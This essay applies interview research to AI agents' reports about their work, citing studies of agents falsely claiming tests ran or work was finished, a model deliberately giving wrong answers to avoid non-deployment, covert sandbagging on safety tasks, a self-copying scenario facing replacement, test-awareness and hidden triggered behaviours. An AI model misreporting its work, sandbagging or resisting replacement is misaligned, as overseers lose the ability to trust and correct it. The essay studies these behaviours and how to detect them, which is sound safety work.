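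Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally follow the plan at the expense of the log. But the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of .55. The measure is crude because each report had only about four claims, and it can't show why this happens. Still, it suggests that an agent may sometimes describe how the work should have gone, like the applicant who says what they usually do. Asking "Did you complete the plan?" makes that kind of answer easier to give than asking what the agent ran after its last edit.

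### Actions and outcomes

An agent's report usually mixes claims about actions with claims about outcomes. One line in the log can confirm a claim about an action, such as "I ran the tests." The log can confirm a claim about an outcome, such as "The invoices now show the right date," only if the agent did something that would have revealed a wrong date. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, 62.7% of claims described actions, 32.0% described outcomes, and 5.3% stated that the agent had not done something.

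Some of the unsupported claims they found are simple. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push command. By contrast, a claim to have posted a review comment matched a single command that posted it.

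The researchers tried to measure how common such claims were by having a language model compare the claims with the logs. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, the model had marked 66 of the claims as supported, while the human coder marked only 36. Cohen's kappa was .185, so they drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The omission figure is safer because a lenient model would match too many actions to the reports and undercount omissions.

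Yang and colleagues used the same collection of sessions and had people annotate the reports. To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, they separately examined 339 claims that a developer challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Misread results, evidence credited to the wrong file or version, and faulty technical explanations were each much less common. The sample favours errors that developers noticed, so the mix might be different among false claims that nobody challenged.

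In many of the cases where agents overstated the outcome, they had done real work. In one session an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported, "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy that the request concerned. Checking the log would have confirmed both the tests and the push. The developer found the problem by looking at the original request, which still showed conflicts.

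*AgentSWE* shows that a true statement about past work can be a poor guide to the outcome a customer cares about. Agents that built other agents could test them on a few visible examples before handing them over. Eleven builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on those examples but averaged 9.9 on new cases. A builder could truthfully have reported its score of 90, but that score would not have supported a claim that the product was ready.

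The researchers compared the builders' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted claims of completed work in 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. All nine of these reports claimed success, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. In 13 of 33 deliveries where builders had added features to an existing agent, that agent also reported outcomes that its own records contradicted.

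| Source | Reports examined | What counted as a fault | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | Claiming a complete review with a file unread | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | Not mentioning that the review was incomplete | 18.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
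| *AgentSWE* | 61 final reports by builders | Claiming a completion that the records contradict | 14.8% |

These shares can't be used to rank the agents, because each study counted something different. A report with one exaggerated explanation would count against an agent in Yang's study but not in the others. In all the studies, though, false claims about finished work were common enough to justify checking reports routinely, not just when something looks suspicious. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a challenged claim took developers another 4.3 messages on average.

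### Changing the report that the agent has to write

Smyth's agents misled their readers even though the instructions asked how they had scoped the review, so a general request for an account of the work isn't enough. A more exact request may do better. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested this with six models and 3,600 responses written after a tool had failed. For some responses the models had ordinary instructions, for some they were also told to be transparent, and for others they had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators then marked the errors.

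| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The general instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut false reports of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, the rates fell to 0% and 2.0%, respectively. Naming the fields seems to have made the results depend less on how each model understood "transparent".

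This is the most direct evidence here that changing the requested report can change its accuracy. But the case was favourable, because a tool had failed, so there was always something to enter in a field for limitations, and the model had probably received an error message. An agent that stops reading after 300 of 519 files gets no such message. A fair test would also include jobs that went well, to check whether the form makes agents report problems that don't exist.

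The information an agent receives from its tools can matter as much as the question. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) varied the clarity of tool output and measured how often agents overclaimed, for example by reporting that an archive contains only 20 documents when a search of it returned 20. With misleading output, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the kind of error. Clear output reduced this to 8% for claims about scope, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty. It hardly helped when agents had to say where an identifier came from, and they still made errors 94% of the time. A developer who rewrites only the question will therefore miss errors caused by the tools' output.

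### Confessions

A report form works only if the model has some reason to fill it in honestly. During training, a grader rewards the model's answers, and an answer that hides a fault may score better than one that admits it. Manas Joglekar and other researchers at OpenAI tried to remove this conflict between honesty and reward by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, which they call a confession.

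OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. After the model has answered the user, it receives a message asking for a report on that answer. The report must contain:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

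A second model grades the confession only for honesty, checking that the list of goals is complete, the analysis is accurate, and all the uncertainties are included. The reward for the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting what it did. Job interviews have no real equivalent, because an applicant who admits to a serious failure usually risks losing the job.

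In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right. In its confession, it listed the word counts as a separate requirement and wrote that it had failed to meet them, which anyone could check by counting the words.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might not also learn to deceive the second grader, which judges its confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the first grader 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If the second grader accepts a true confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, confessing earns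 more reward than denying. The argument depends on the second grader being more likely to accept the truth than a lie, so it is weaker when a fault is hard to demonstrate or when a false report of success is just as convincing.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader that counted words badly. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. An equally weak grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the argument in the case of one kind of fault that is easy to point out.

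Across a set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Someone deciding whether to trust a confession needs to know the share of violations that go unconfessed. The 4.4% doesn't give this, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model broke its instructions in half of the cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, but if it broke them in only a tenth of cases, the share would be 44%.

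OpenAI attributes most of the missed violations to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. Training a model to be honest won't help it report an error it hasn't detected. In its follow-up, Barak's team compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed a particular requirement, and less likely to write that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because it had mostly reported this correctly from the start. The model may have improved partly by checking more carefully, as well as by being more honest.

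On one test, the model's confessions appeared to get worse after training. In this test, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had wanted to stay below the limit. It is easy to verify that the answers were wrong, but much harder to check from outside why the model gave them.

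Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They compared how well a monitor, another model that looks for signs of particular behaviour, did with a model's confession and with its written reasoning. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with the confession. Those tests mostly concerned whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which a confession isn't designed to reveal because it reports broken instructions.

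A report can also list every command correctly without disclosing that the agent held back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on coding tasks presented as safety research and did not disclose it. The model completed about 10% of graded items on those tasks, compared with about 16% when the same kind of work was presented as capabilities research.

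Confession training changes the same model that does the work, so it could affect the quality of that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers switch off during the main task and switch on for the report. Training the adapter therefore can't alter how the model behaves during the task. The persona's statements could still be false, so a developer would need to compare them with the log.

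### The invoice question as a past-behaviour question

In the invoice case, the developer's original question was "What did you test?" The agent could reply, "I always run the relevant tests after a change", which is a pseudo-story, or repeat that it has fixed and tested the program. A past-behaviour version would limit the question to one version of the program and ask for details that the log records:

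"Which automated tests did you run after your last edit to the billing program? If you ran none, write 'none'. Give the command you used, the number of tests that ran, passed and failed, and the name of each failing test. List the tests you did not run. Did you also use this version to create an invoice dated the last day of a month? If so, what date did the invoice show?"

The STAR parts carry over with small changes.

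| Part | What the agent should state | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The version of the program it delivered | A later edit in the log |
| Task | The requested change to month-end dates | A different request from the developer |
| Action | The test command it ran and the tests it left out | No such command, or a different list of tests |
| Result | 38 passes, 2 failures and the date on the invoice | Different numbers in the log, or a different date on the invoice |

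Smyth's omissions are the reason for asking the agent to list tests that did not run. An agent that ran 40 tests and reports only the 38 passes has said nothing false, but a blank or incorrect list of missing tests would be easy to spot. Permission to write "none" lets the agent answer honestly when it has nothing to list, an option that the students who invented examples may have felt they lacked. The question about the invoice asks for an outcome and the action that would have revealed it. If the agent never created an invoice, the developer knows that nobody has checked the date yet and can check it in a minute.

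The developer could also give the agent these questions before it starts. The agent could then run tests it might otherwise have skipped and save the results. But it might put its effort into whatever the form mentions and neglect the rest. The interview experiments can't show which effect would be larger, because their respondents were describing things they had already done.

Anyone who tries the new question should also count the true claims the agent stops making. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to say less. They describe an agent that reported adding an explanatory label in seven places, when one of the seven had only the supporting code. A good correction would still report the six finished places and name the unfinished one. An agent that replied "I cannot confirm any of the changes" would avoid the false claim, but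 the developer would have to check all seven places.

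## Questions about what the system would do

A situational question describes a situation and asks what the respondent would do in it. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent what it would report if two tests failed an hour before a release. If the agent has never worked on a release, the developer can't find the answer in any log.

In 1980, the psychologist Gary Latham and three colleagues introduced job interview questions about what applicants would do in a hypothetical situation. In one of their questions, as Levashina and colleagues recount, sawmill workers had to choose between going to work and caring for ill relatives. Latham's team considered such a dilemma essential. Each option has a drawback, so applicants can't easily tell which answer the employer wants, whereas the preferred answer to "What would you do if you noticed a safety hazard?" is obvious. Many later researchers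 left the dilemma out. When Levashina's team reviewed the field in 2014, nobody had tested whether it makes faking harder.

### Intention or knowledge

Latham's team reasoned that people tend to do what they intend to do, so a stated intention should predict later behaviour. Other researchers think the question mainly shows whether applicants know how to handle the situation. A sawmill worker may know that a good employee would phone the foreman, and give that answer without intending to phone. Levashina and colleagues point out that the choice of theory affects the scoring. An employer who wants to measure intentions should give full marks for the right action, while one measuring knowledge should also reward applicants for explaining their choice and weighing the alternatives.

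Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues (2015), in *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?*, tested the intention theory by comparing what people said they would do with what they then did. They interviewed 101 students at a Dutch university for a fictitious job as a sales manager. The 12 questions described situations such as a meeting with an employee who keeps neglecting his duties despite several warnings. The students faced six of these situations in a simulation later that day and the other six in a second simulation two weeks later. In both, an actor on video spoke to them and a webcam recorded their replies. Each simulation also included six situations that the interview had not covered.

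Raters scored how closely the students' behaviour matched their interview answers, from 1 (very different) to 5 (highly similar). The average was 4.00 on the first day and 3.46 two weeks later. The students largely did what they had said they would do, although remembering their answers may have raised the first day's average.

However, the interview predicted performance about as well in new situations as in those it had asked about. On the first day, interview scores correlated .64 with performance in the situations it had asked about and .58 with performance in the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two weeks later, both correlations were .49. If the interview worked by measuring intentions, it should have predicted performance best in the situations it had asked about, so the scores must have reflected something more general than plans for particular situations.

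Part of the link between interview and simulation scores seems to come from skill at working out what a situation calls for. After each session, the students wrote down which qualities they thought each situation was testing. Those who guessed better in the interview also scored higher in it (a correlation of .33) and in both simulations (.48 and .39). When the researchers controlled for this skill, the correlation of .64 fell to .56, so the skill explains some but not most of the link. Assessors graded both the interview and the simulation, so guessing what they wanted helped in both. But Oostrom and colleagues also cite two studies in which the skill correlated with performance in real jobs, at .27 and .29.

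### Situational and past-behaviour questions compared

Levashina and colleagues report that Taylor and Small (2002) found average validities of .25 for situational questions and .31 for past-behaviour questions. *The impact of job complexity and study design* (2004), a meta-analysis of 54 studies covering 5,536 people, produced nearly the same figures, .26 and .31. These are uncorrected correlations. Raters agreed about equally well on both kinds of answer.

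The two meta-analyses disagree about complex jobs:

| Meta-analysis | Situational, simpler jobs | Situational, complex jobs | Past-behaviour, simpler jobs | Past-behaviour, complex jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Small (2002) | .26 | .23 | .40 | .31 |
| *The impact of job complexity and study design* (2004) | .27 | .18 | .30 | .31 |

In Taylor and Small's data, both types of question predicted performance less well in complex jobs, and the drop was larger for past-behaviour questions. In the 2004 data, only situational questions predicted performance less well in complex jobs. Huffcutt, Weekley and colleagues' *Comparison of situational and behavior description interview questions for higher-level positions* (2001) had also found situational questions much less effective for military officers and district managers. Later studies of complex jobs gave mixed results. One found correlations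 of .41 for situational questions and .34 for past-behaviour questions, while another found .09 and .32.

A fairer comparison uses questions written to measure the same qualities in both formats. *A tale of two formats* (Huffcutt, Weyhrauch and Culbertson, 2017) pooled 29 such comparisons covering 8,148 people and found an average observed correlation of .40 between applicants' scores on the two formats. With that correlation, about 63 of every 100 applicants in the top half on one format would also be in the top half on the other. The two formats therefore measure partly different things, even when they are meant to measure the same quality. The meta-analysis also found a higher validity for situational questions (.23) than for past-behaviour questions (.18), the reverse of the usual order. The earlier lead of .05 or .06 for past-behaviour questions is too small and inconsistent to justify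 dropping situational ones, and Levashina and colleagues report that researchers commonly recommend using both.

Situational answers are harder to check, because no event has happened yet. An employer can check "I would refund the postage" only when a parcel arrives late, which might take months. A developer can instead create the situation and run a model through it a hundred times. The developer can then treat the model's answer as a prediction of how often it will do what it said, and compare that with the actual rate.

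### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison with nine behavioural evaluations. Some tested whether a model lies under pressure, treats demographic groups differently, uses a forbidden tool, or picks a wrong exam answer because it earns more points. The researchers tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

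Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In one that measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, each condition is an exam subject such as chemistry. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and whenever it is right, a simulated user insists on a different option. The measured rate is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. Separately, the researchers describe the situation to the model and ask how often it would change its answer in 100 such cases. They correlate its predictions with the measured rates across all the subjects. A high correlation means that the model tends to predict higher rates for subjects where it changes its answer more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions can't be used to identify where it is most sycophantic.

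Blandfort and Pawar varied both how much information the model received and whom the question was about:

| Question | Information given | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| How often would you do this? | A description | .04 |
| How often would capable AI agents in general do this? | A description | .16 |
| In which of two situations would you be more likely to do this? | Two descriptions | .22 |
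| How often would you do this? | The model's record in other conditions | .19 |
| The same question about the model, put to a different model | The same record | .28 |
| How often would you do this? | The exact test items | .24 |
| How often would capable AI agents in general do this? | The exact test items | .28 |

If a developer used a model's predictions to pick out the riskier half of a large set of situations, they would sort about 51 in 100 correctly with a correlation of .04 and about 58 with a correlation of .24, compared with 50 by guessing. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the measured rates, which would keep even a perfect predictor from reaching a correlation of 1. But when the model saw the exact items, a typical set of predictions still reached only 27% of the highest correlation possible given that noise.

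Seeing the items made the answers more accurate, but asking the model about itself added no detectable accuracy. The general question did slightly better (.28 against .24), though the difference is small enough to be chance. Each model's answers about itself correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with that of the other models. The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated .35 with a model's behaviour, higher than the model's own answers did.

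Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about AI assistants, but know little about their own peculiarities. In one modest exception, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of .12 with its own behaviour after the researchers allowed for how other models behaved. This correlation came mostly from the evaluations of sycophancy and demographic bias, and the researchers caution that a model could achieve it just by reading the items well.

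A model can only show self-knowledge if its behaviour differs from that of other models. On exam knowledge, the models found the same subjects hard, so there was little individual behaviour to predict. They differed most in an evaluation where the model acts as an airline's booking agent and a customer presses it to break the rules. The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor overall, with a correlation of .53, but in this evaluation its correlation was −.09. The correlation for the model's own predictions was only .11, even though it had seen the opening of each case. Both figures are rough because there were just seven conditions to predict, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on similar models, or on the model's own account, when the model may be unusual.

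Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that suited every model, the correlation for direct self-reports was only .02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones, with a plausible range for the difference of −.12 to .17. Training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next answer, such as its second word, raised its accuracy on new prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation for its reports about its general tendencies barely changed, moving from .18 to .19. Training models on records of their own tendencies improved their predictions of those tendencies, but it also altered the behaviour they were predicting.

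### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changed the rates it gave. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave themselves rates that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave to AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than other agents.

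Blandfort and Pawar looked at the individual answers to see how this happens. A model asked "would you" often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and answered exactly 0, but it estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents. In 27% of pairs of answers about the same item, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher number for other agents, while the reverse happened in only 3%. Like the applicant's "I stay calm and listen", the policy answer gives a rule but not how often the speaker breaks it.

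A blunter question can make this worse. When the researchers said they would count how often a model chose a wrong answer for extra points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Promising anonymity did not stop the denials. When the researchers asked the question in slang and added that models do this all the time, only one model gave informative answers.

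Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the flattery but doesn't make the estimates more accurate. With only a description to go on, models understated their behaviour by 19 points on average when the question was about "you" and by 7 points when it was about AI agents. The average understatement was smaller for AI agents because the general question produced more overestimates, which offset the underestimates. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for "you" and 27 for AI agents. On the exam with extra points for wrong answers, the models' average estimate for themselves was nearly right, while their estimate for AI agents was 31 points too high. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the general answer is accurate for a particular model.

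### Correlations within a model and between models

These correlations don't measure the same thing as interview validity, which compares applicants with each other. Blandfort and Pawar's .24 is a correlation across situations for a single model, averaged over models and evaluations. A developer can't use it to judge which of two models is safer, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the .25 for situational interview questions.

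A correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low. Suppose a coding agent predicts that it would omit a failed test from 1% of its reports on short jobs, 2% on long jobs and 3% just before a deadline. If the true rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is one-twentieth of the true rate.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares models in a way that is closer to an interview study. Twenty-four models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, then chose between selfish and generous options in 17 scenarios. The correlation between self-ratings and choices was .36, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.04 to .66.

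Andric also reports that the models rated themselves as 77.5% altruistic and acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. That gap is hard to interpret because the 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. A model that rates itself 5.65 has not predicted that it will choose the generous option in 77.5% of cases. Andric also measured behaviour through written answers, asking the models to imagine advising a friend and reply with A or B. To measure overconfidence, it would be better to ask each model how many of the 17 generous options it would choose.

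### What a questionnaire leaves out

Many safety tests use situational questions like Andric's, in which a model reads a short scenario and picks an option. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are poor evidence about agents, which can use tools and act over long periods. A developer who treats the answers as a measure of safety has to assume that they carry over from the bare model to the model working as an agent, and from the described scenarios to all the real situations that matter.

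The main example is a model that learns its developer will replace it the next day. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few sentences stating that it has seen an email about its retirement, that it could secretly copy itself, and that the copy could go on pursuing its goals. It then has to say whether it would make the copy. An agent at work would see a stream of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade meant its replacement and that it could make a copy.

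The agent's situation also changes over time. An agent makes plans, stores notes and reacts to the results of its actions, so harm may come from a series of steps that each look harmless. The agent has no chance to do any of this when it gives a single answer to a described scenario.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young back their argument with studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, findings that models solve more problems when they have tools show that agents are more capable, but their inclinations might still be the same. The two researchers call their evidence preliminary and regard the question as empirically open.

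Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models predict their own behavior poorly even without tools or long tasks. Most of their single-turn evaluations involved neither, and the models were given the exact questions, yet the predictions were still weak. Their agentic evaluations can't separate poor self-knowledge from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction, because the models were given only its opening.

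More encouragingly, Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings. But they object that this research lacks a baseline that predicts behaviour without asking the model. Suppose a model says it values honesty and then tells the truth in 95% of cases. The match is less impressive if ten other models would have made the same claim and behaved the same way. A developer who only wants a forecast may not mind whether it comes from the model's answer or a baseline, but an answer that every model would give can't show whether this model is an exception.

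### Training a model to report hidden behaviour

Situational questions work only if the developer thinks of the right situation. A model may have learned a behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to recipes only when they contain fish. A developer who asks about medical advice or computer code will not find it.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to get models to report such behaviour without being asked about it. Like *Split Personality Training*, their method adds an adapter to each model suspected of it. The method needs access to the model's internal activity and to the training data that may have caused the behaviour.

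The method records the model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while the model reads up to 500 prompts from that data. It does the same for an equal number of ordinary prompts, then takes the difference between the two averages, which should represent what the model learned. The researchers then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how it responds. On its own, this can make a model perform the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, a model that has learned to switch to French might answer in French. The training therefore also penalises activity that moves too far from coherent English description.

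Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, with seven different hidden behaviours, and it detected all seven. They compared it with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on a collection of models with known behaviours and then applies it to new ones. The earlier method's share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour that the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of such false reports.

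The training questions may contribute to this. Each comes with the start of an answer for the model to continue, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is". That wording presupposes that the model has something to disclose, much as a past-behaviour question can push an applicant with no suitable example to invent one.

A developer should therefore treat the report as a lead. The developer can check the claim "I put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes" by requesting 20 fish recipes and 20 others and comparing the ingredients. A report that omits the condition is harder to use. In the French case, the judge compared reports with the statement that the model switches from English to French, which omits the rare marker that triggers the switch. A developer who received that statement as a report and tried ten ordinary prompts would see ten English replies, and might wrongly dismiss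 it as false.

### When the model suspects a test

Running a model through a situation shows what it would do only if it behaves the same way outside the test. It may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Neither model ever misbehaved, in 24 versions with 20 runs each. The researchers acknowledge that their controls can't show whether the models are well behaved or recognised the scenarios as tests.

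Evaluation awareness can even make an accurate answer look wrong. Suppose a coding agent hides failed tests in 1% of its reports when a task looks like an evaluation and in 10% otherwise. A developer who uses evaluation results to check the agent's prediction about ordinary work will judge a correct prediction of 10% too high and an incorrect prediction of 1% accurate. Interview researchers would call the evaluation results a contaminated criterion.

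Oostrom's students also benefited from guessing what the assessors were looking for, and the same skill seems to help people in real jobs, where they have to work out what customers and managers want. A model that can recognise a test, however, could score better on it without getting better at its ordinary work.

A situational question is openly hypothetical, which encourages a model to give an answer that looks good. A short scenario that states the moral stakes can have the same effect. Developers can make a staged situation less obvious by burying the important facts among routine messages, as in the example of the model facing replacement. They can also compare staged runs with logs from ordinary use. If the model behaves differently in the two, it may have recognized the test, or differences between the tasks may have affected its behavior.

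### Testing answers when there is no behaviour to observe

Some situations are too dangerous, expensive or rare to stage. Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They have no real payments to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers change when they should and not otherwise. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose applying these checks from stated-preference economics to AI models.

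Researchers gave six models the text of a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost it a fixed annual tax for five years. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, along with the household's income, the amount of improvement and the area it covered, and collected 16,200 votes.

Nobody knows the correct value of the clean-up, but some patterns of answers are clearly unreasonable. Support should fall as the tax rises. A clean-up that includes everything in a smaller one should be worth at least as much. Richer households should be willing to pay more.

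Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first check. At an income of $75,000, it voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Support at $3,000 fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did well on some checks, but in five of eight comparisons their votes implied a lower value for cleaning up a whole region than for cleaning up the local area inside it. The survey always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers had not yet tried the reverse order, so some of Haiku's yes votes might reflect a tendency to choose the second option.

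Another check is to ask for the same value in a different way. In an earlier round, four of the models had to name the highest tax they would recommend for a household earning $100,000. Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although in the later vote it supported a tax of $3,000 for a poorer household. When Haiku and GPT-4o could reason before answering, instead of giving only a number, their figures more than doubled. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since even Sonnet 5 and Terra, which passed every scored check of how their votes should change, valued the clean-up at about four and six times, respectively, the average for the people in the original survey.

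The same approach could work for questions about conduct, although Alexander and Kling did not test it on them. Suppose two tests have failed and a developer asks the coding agent, in separate sessions, how often it would leave at least one failure out of its report and how often it would leave out both. Every report that omits both also omits at least one, so the first number can't be smaller. If the agent answers 5% and then 10%, the developer knows without running anything that at least one answer is wrong. The answers also shouldn't change when the developer changes an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the company.

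An agent that answers 0% to everything would pass these checks, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models often give that answer about harmful behaviour. The water survey could expose such fixed answers because it included a change, the rising tax, that had to affect the vote. A developer needs a similar change, such as a version in which the instructions tell the agent to list only the tests that passed. An agent that follows instructions would leave out both failures nearly every time, so if the agent still predicts 0%, its answer doesn't depend on the situation in the question.

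## Follow-up questions that ask for proof

Interviewers use probes, or follow-up questions, to fill gaps in an answer or clarify it. Suppose an applicant says, "I made deliveries much faster." The interviewer could ask, "Could you please elaborate?", or ask how many days a delivery took before and after the change, and who kept the figures. Both questions will probably get a longer answer, but only the second gives the interviewer numbers and a way to check them. Interview research suggests that general requests to elaborate can make applicants less honest.

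### How applicants fake

In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) define faking as consciously distorting answers to get a better score or make a better impression, and divide it into four kinds. In one of their studies, 85 students reported how much they had used each kind in a real job interview.

| Kind of faking | What the applicant does | Students who reported it |
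|---|---|---|
| Slight image creation | Exaggerates real experience or tailors it to the job | 95% |
| Extensive image creation | Invents experience or borrows someone else's | 80% |
| Image protection | Leaves out or hides problems | 86% |
| Ingratiation | Pretends to share the interviewer's views, or flatters | 95% |

The percentages make applicants look worse than the underlying ratings do. On a scale from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"), extensive image creation averaged 1.62.

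Inventing experience seemed to help students in interviews. Levashina and Campion estimated that a student who neither invented nor hid anything in a first-round interview had a 31% chance of getting another interview or a job offer. The chance was 77% for a student who invented a little and 11% for one who hid a little. They advise caution because the sample was small, and the effect of hiding problems could be due to chance. Still, the interviewers do not seem to have penalised invented stories, which is a reason to look for better follow-up questions.

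### Why general probes increased faking

Levashina and Campion expected probes to discourage faking, because an applicant who has to explain a false story risks getting caught. They tested this on 151 students who took practice interviews for a careers course. Each student answered either ten past-behaviour questions or ten situational questions on the same skills. With about half of the students, the interviewer followed every question with at least one standard probe, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" The other students got no probes. Afterwards, all the students filled in the faking questionnaire anonymously.

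The students who got probes reported more faking, with an average of 1.91 compared with 1.52 for the others. This gap gives a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups) of about .67. Probes increased all four kinds of faking. Students reported the least faking after past-behaviour questions without probes (1.41) and the most after situational questions with probes (1.98).

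In informal conversations afterwards, students said they had taken the probes as hints about which parts of an answer mattered, rather than as checks. Campion gives the same explanation in an article from Purdue University, saying that a follow-up reveals what interests the interviewer and that candidates exaggerate or conceal things to match. For example, if an applicant mentions overruling a colleague and the interviewer asks "Tell me why you did that?", the applicant may conclude that the employer values decisiveness and make up a decisive reason.

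The students judged their own faking, and those who got probes also had more chances to speak and therefore to fake. None of the standard probes asked for anything the interviewer could look up. The result is a good reason to avoid "please elaborate", but it may not apply to requests for proof.

Pressing people who have no answer can also lead them to invent one, as some students in the storytelling experiments did. In their 2014 review, Levashina and colleagues cite research on opinion surveys in which people who said "don't know" guessed when interviewers pressed them. So a good probe has to let the respondent repeat "I don't know" or "that never happened".

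### Asking for evidence along with the answer

Asking applicants for detail to support their answers to written questions about their backgrounds has lowered scores instead of encouraging exaggeration. In *Tell Me Some More*, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2012) studied 16,304 applicants for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. The applicants answered dozens of questions by rating their past behaviour from 1 to 5. The researchers added one of four experimental questions, chosen at random, to each applicant's test and required about half of the applicants to support their answer to it in writing. The average answer was 3.83 without this requirement and 3.65 with it, a standardised difference (d) of .16.

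The requirement had more effect (d = .27) on questions whose answers would be hard to check, such as "How often do others rely on your guidance during stressful situations?" It had less effect (d = .09) on questions about more observable behaviour, such as how many times the applicant had helped a new colleague settle in. The researchers suggest that applicants already feel accountable when an employer could check the answer, so having to write down the details adds little. But there were only two questions of each kind, so the gap might partly reflect the particular questions.

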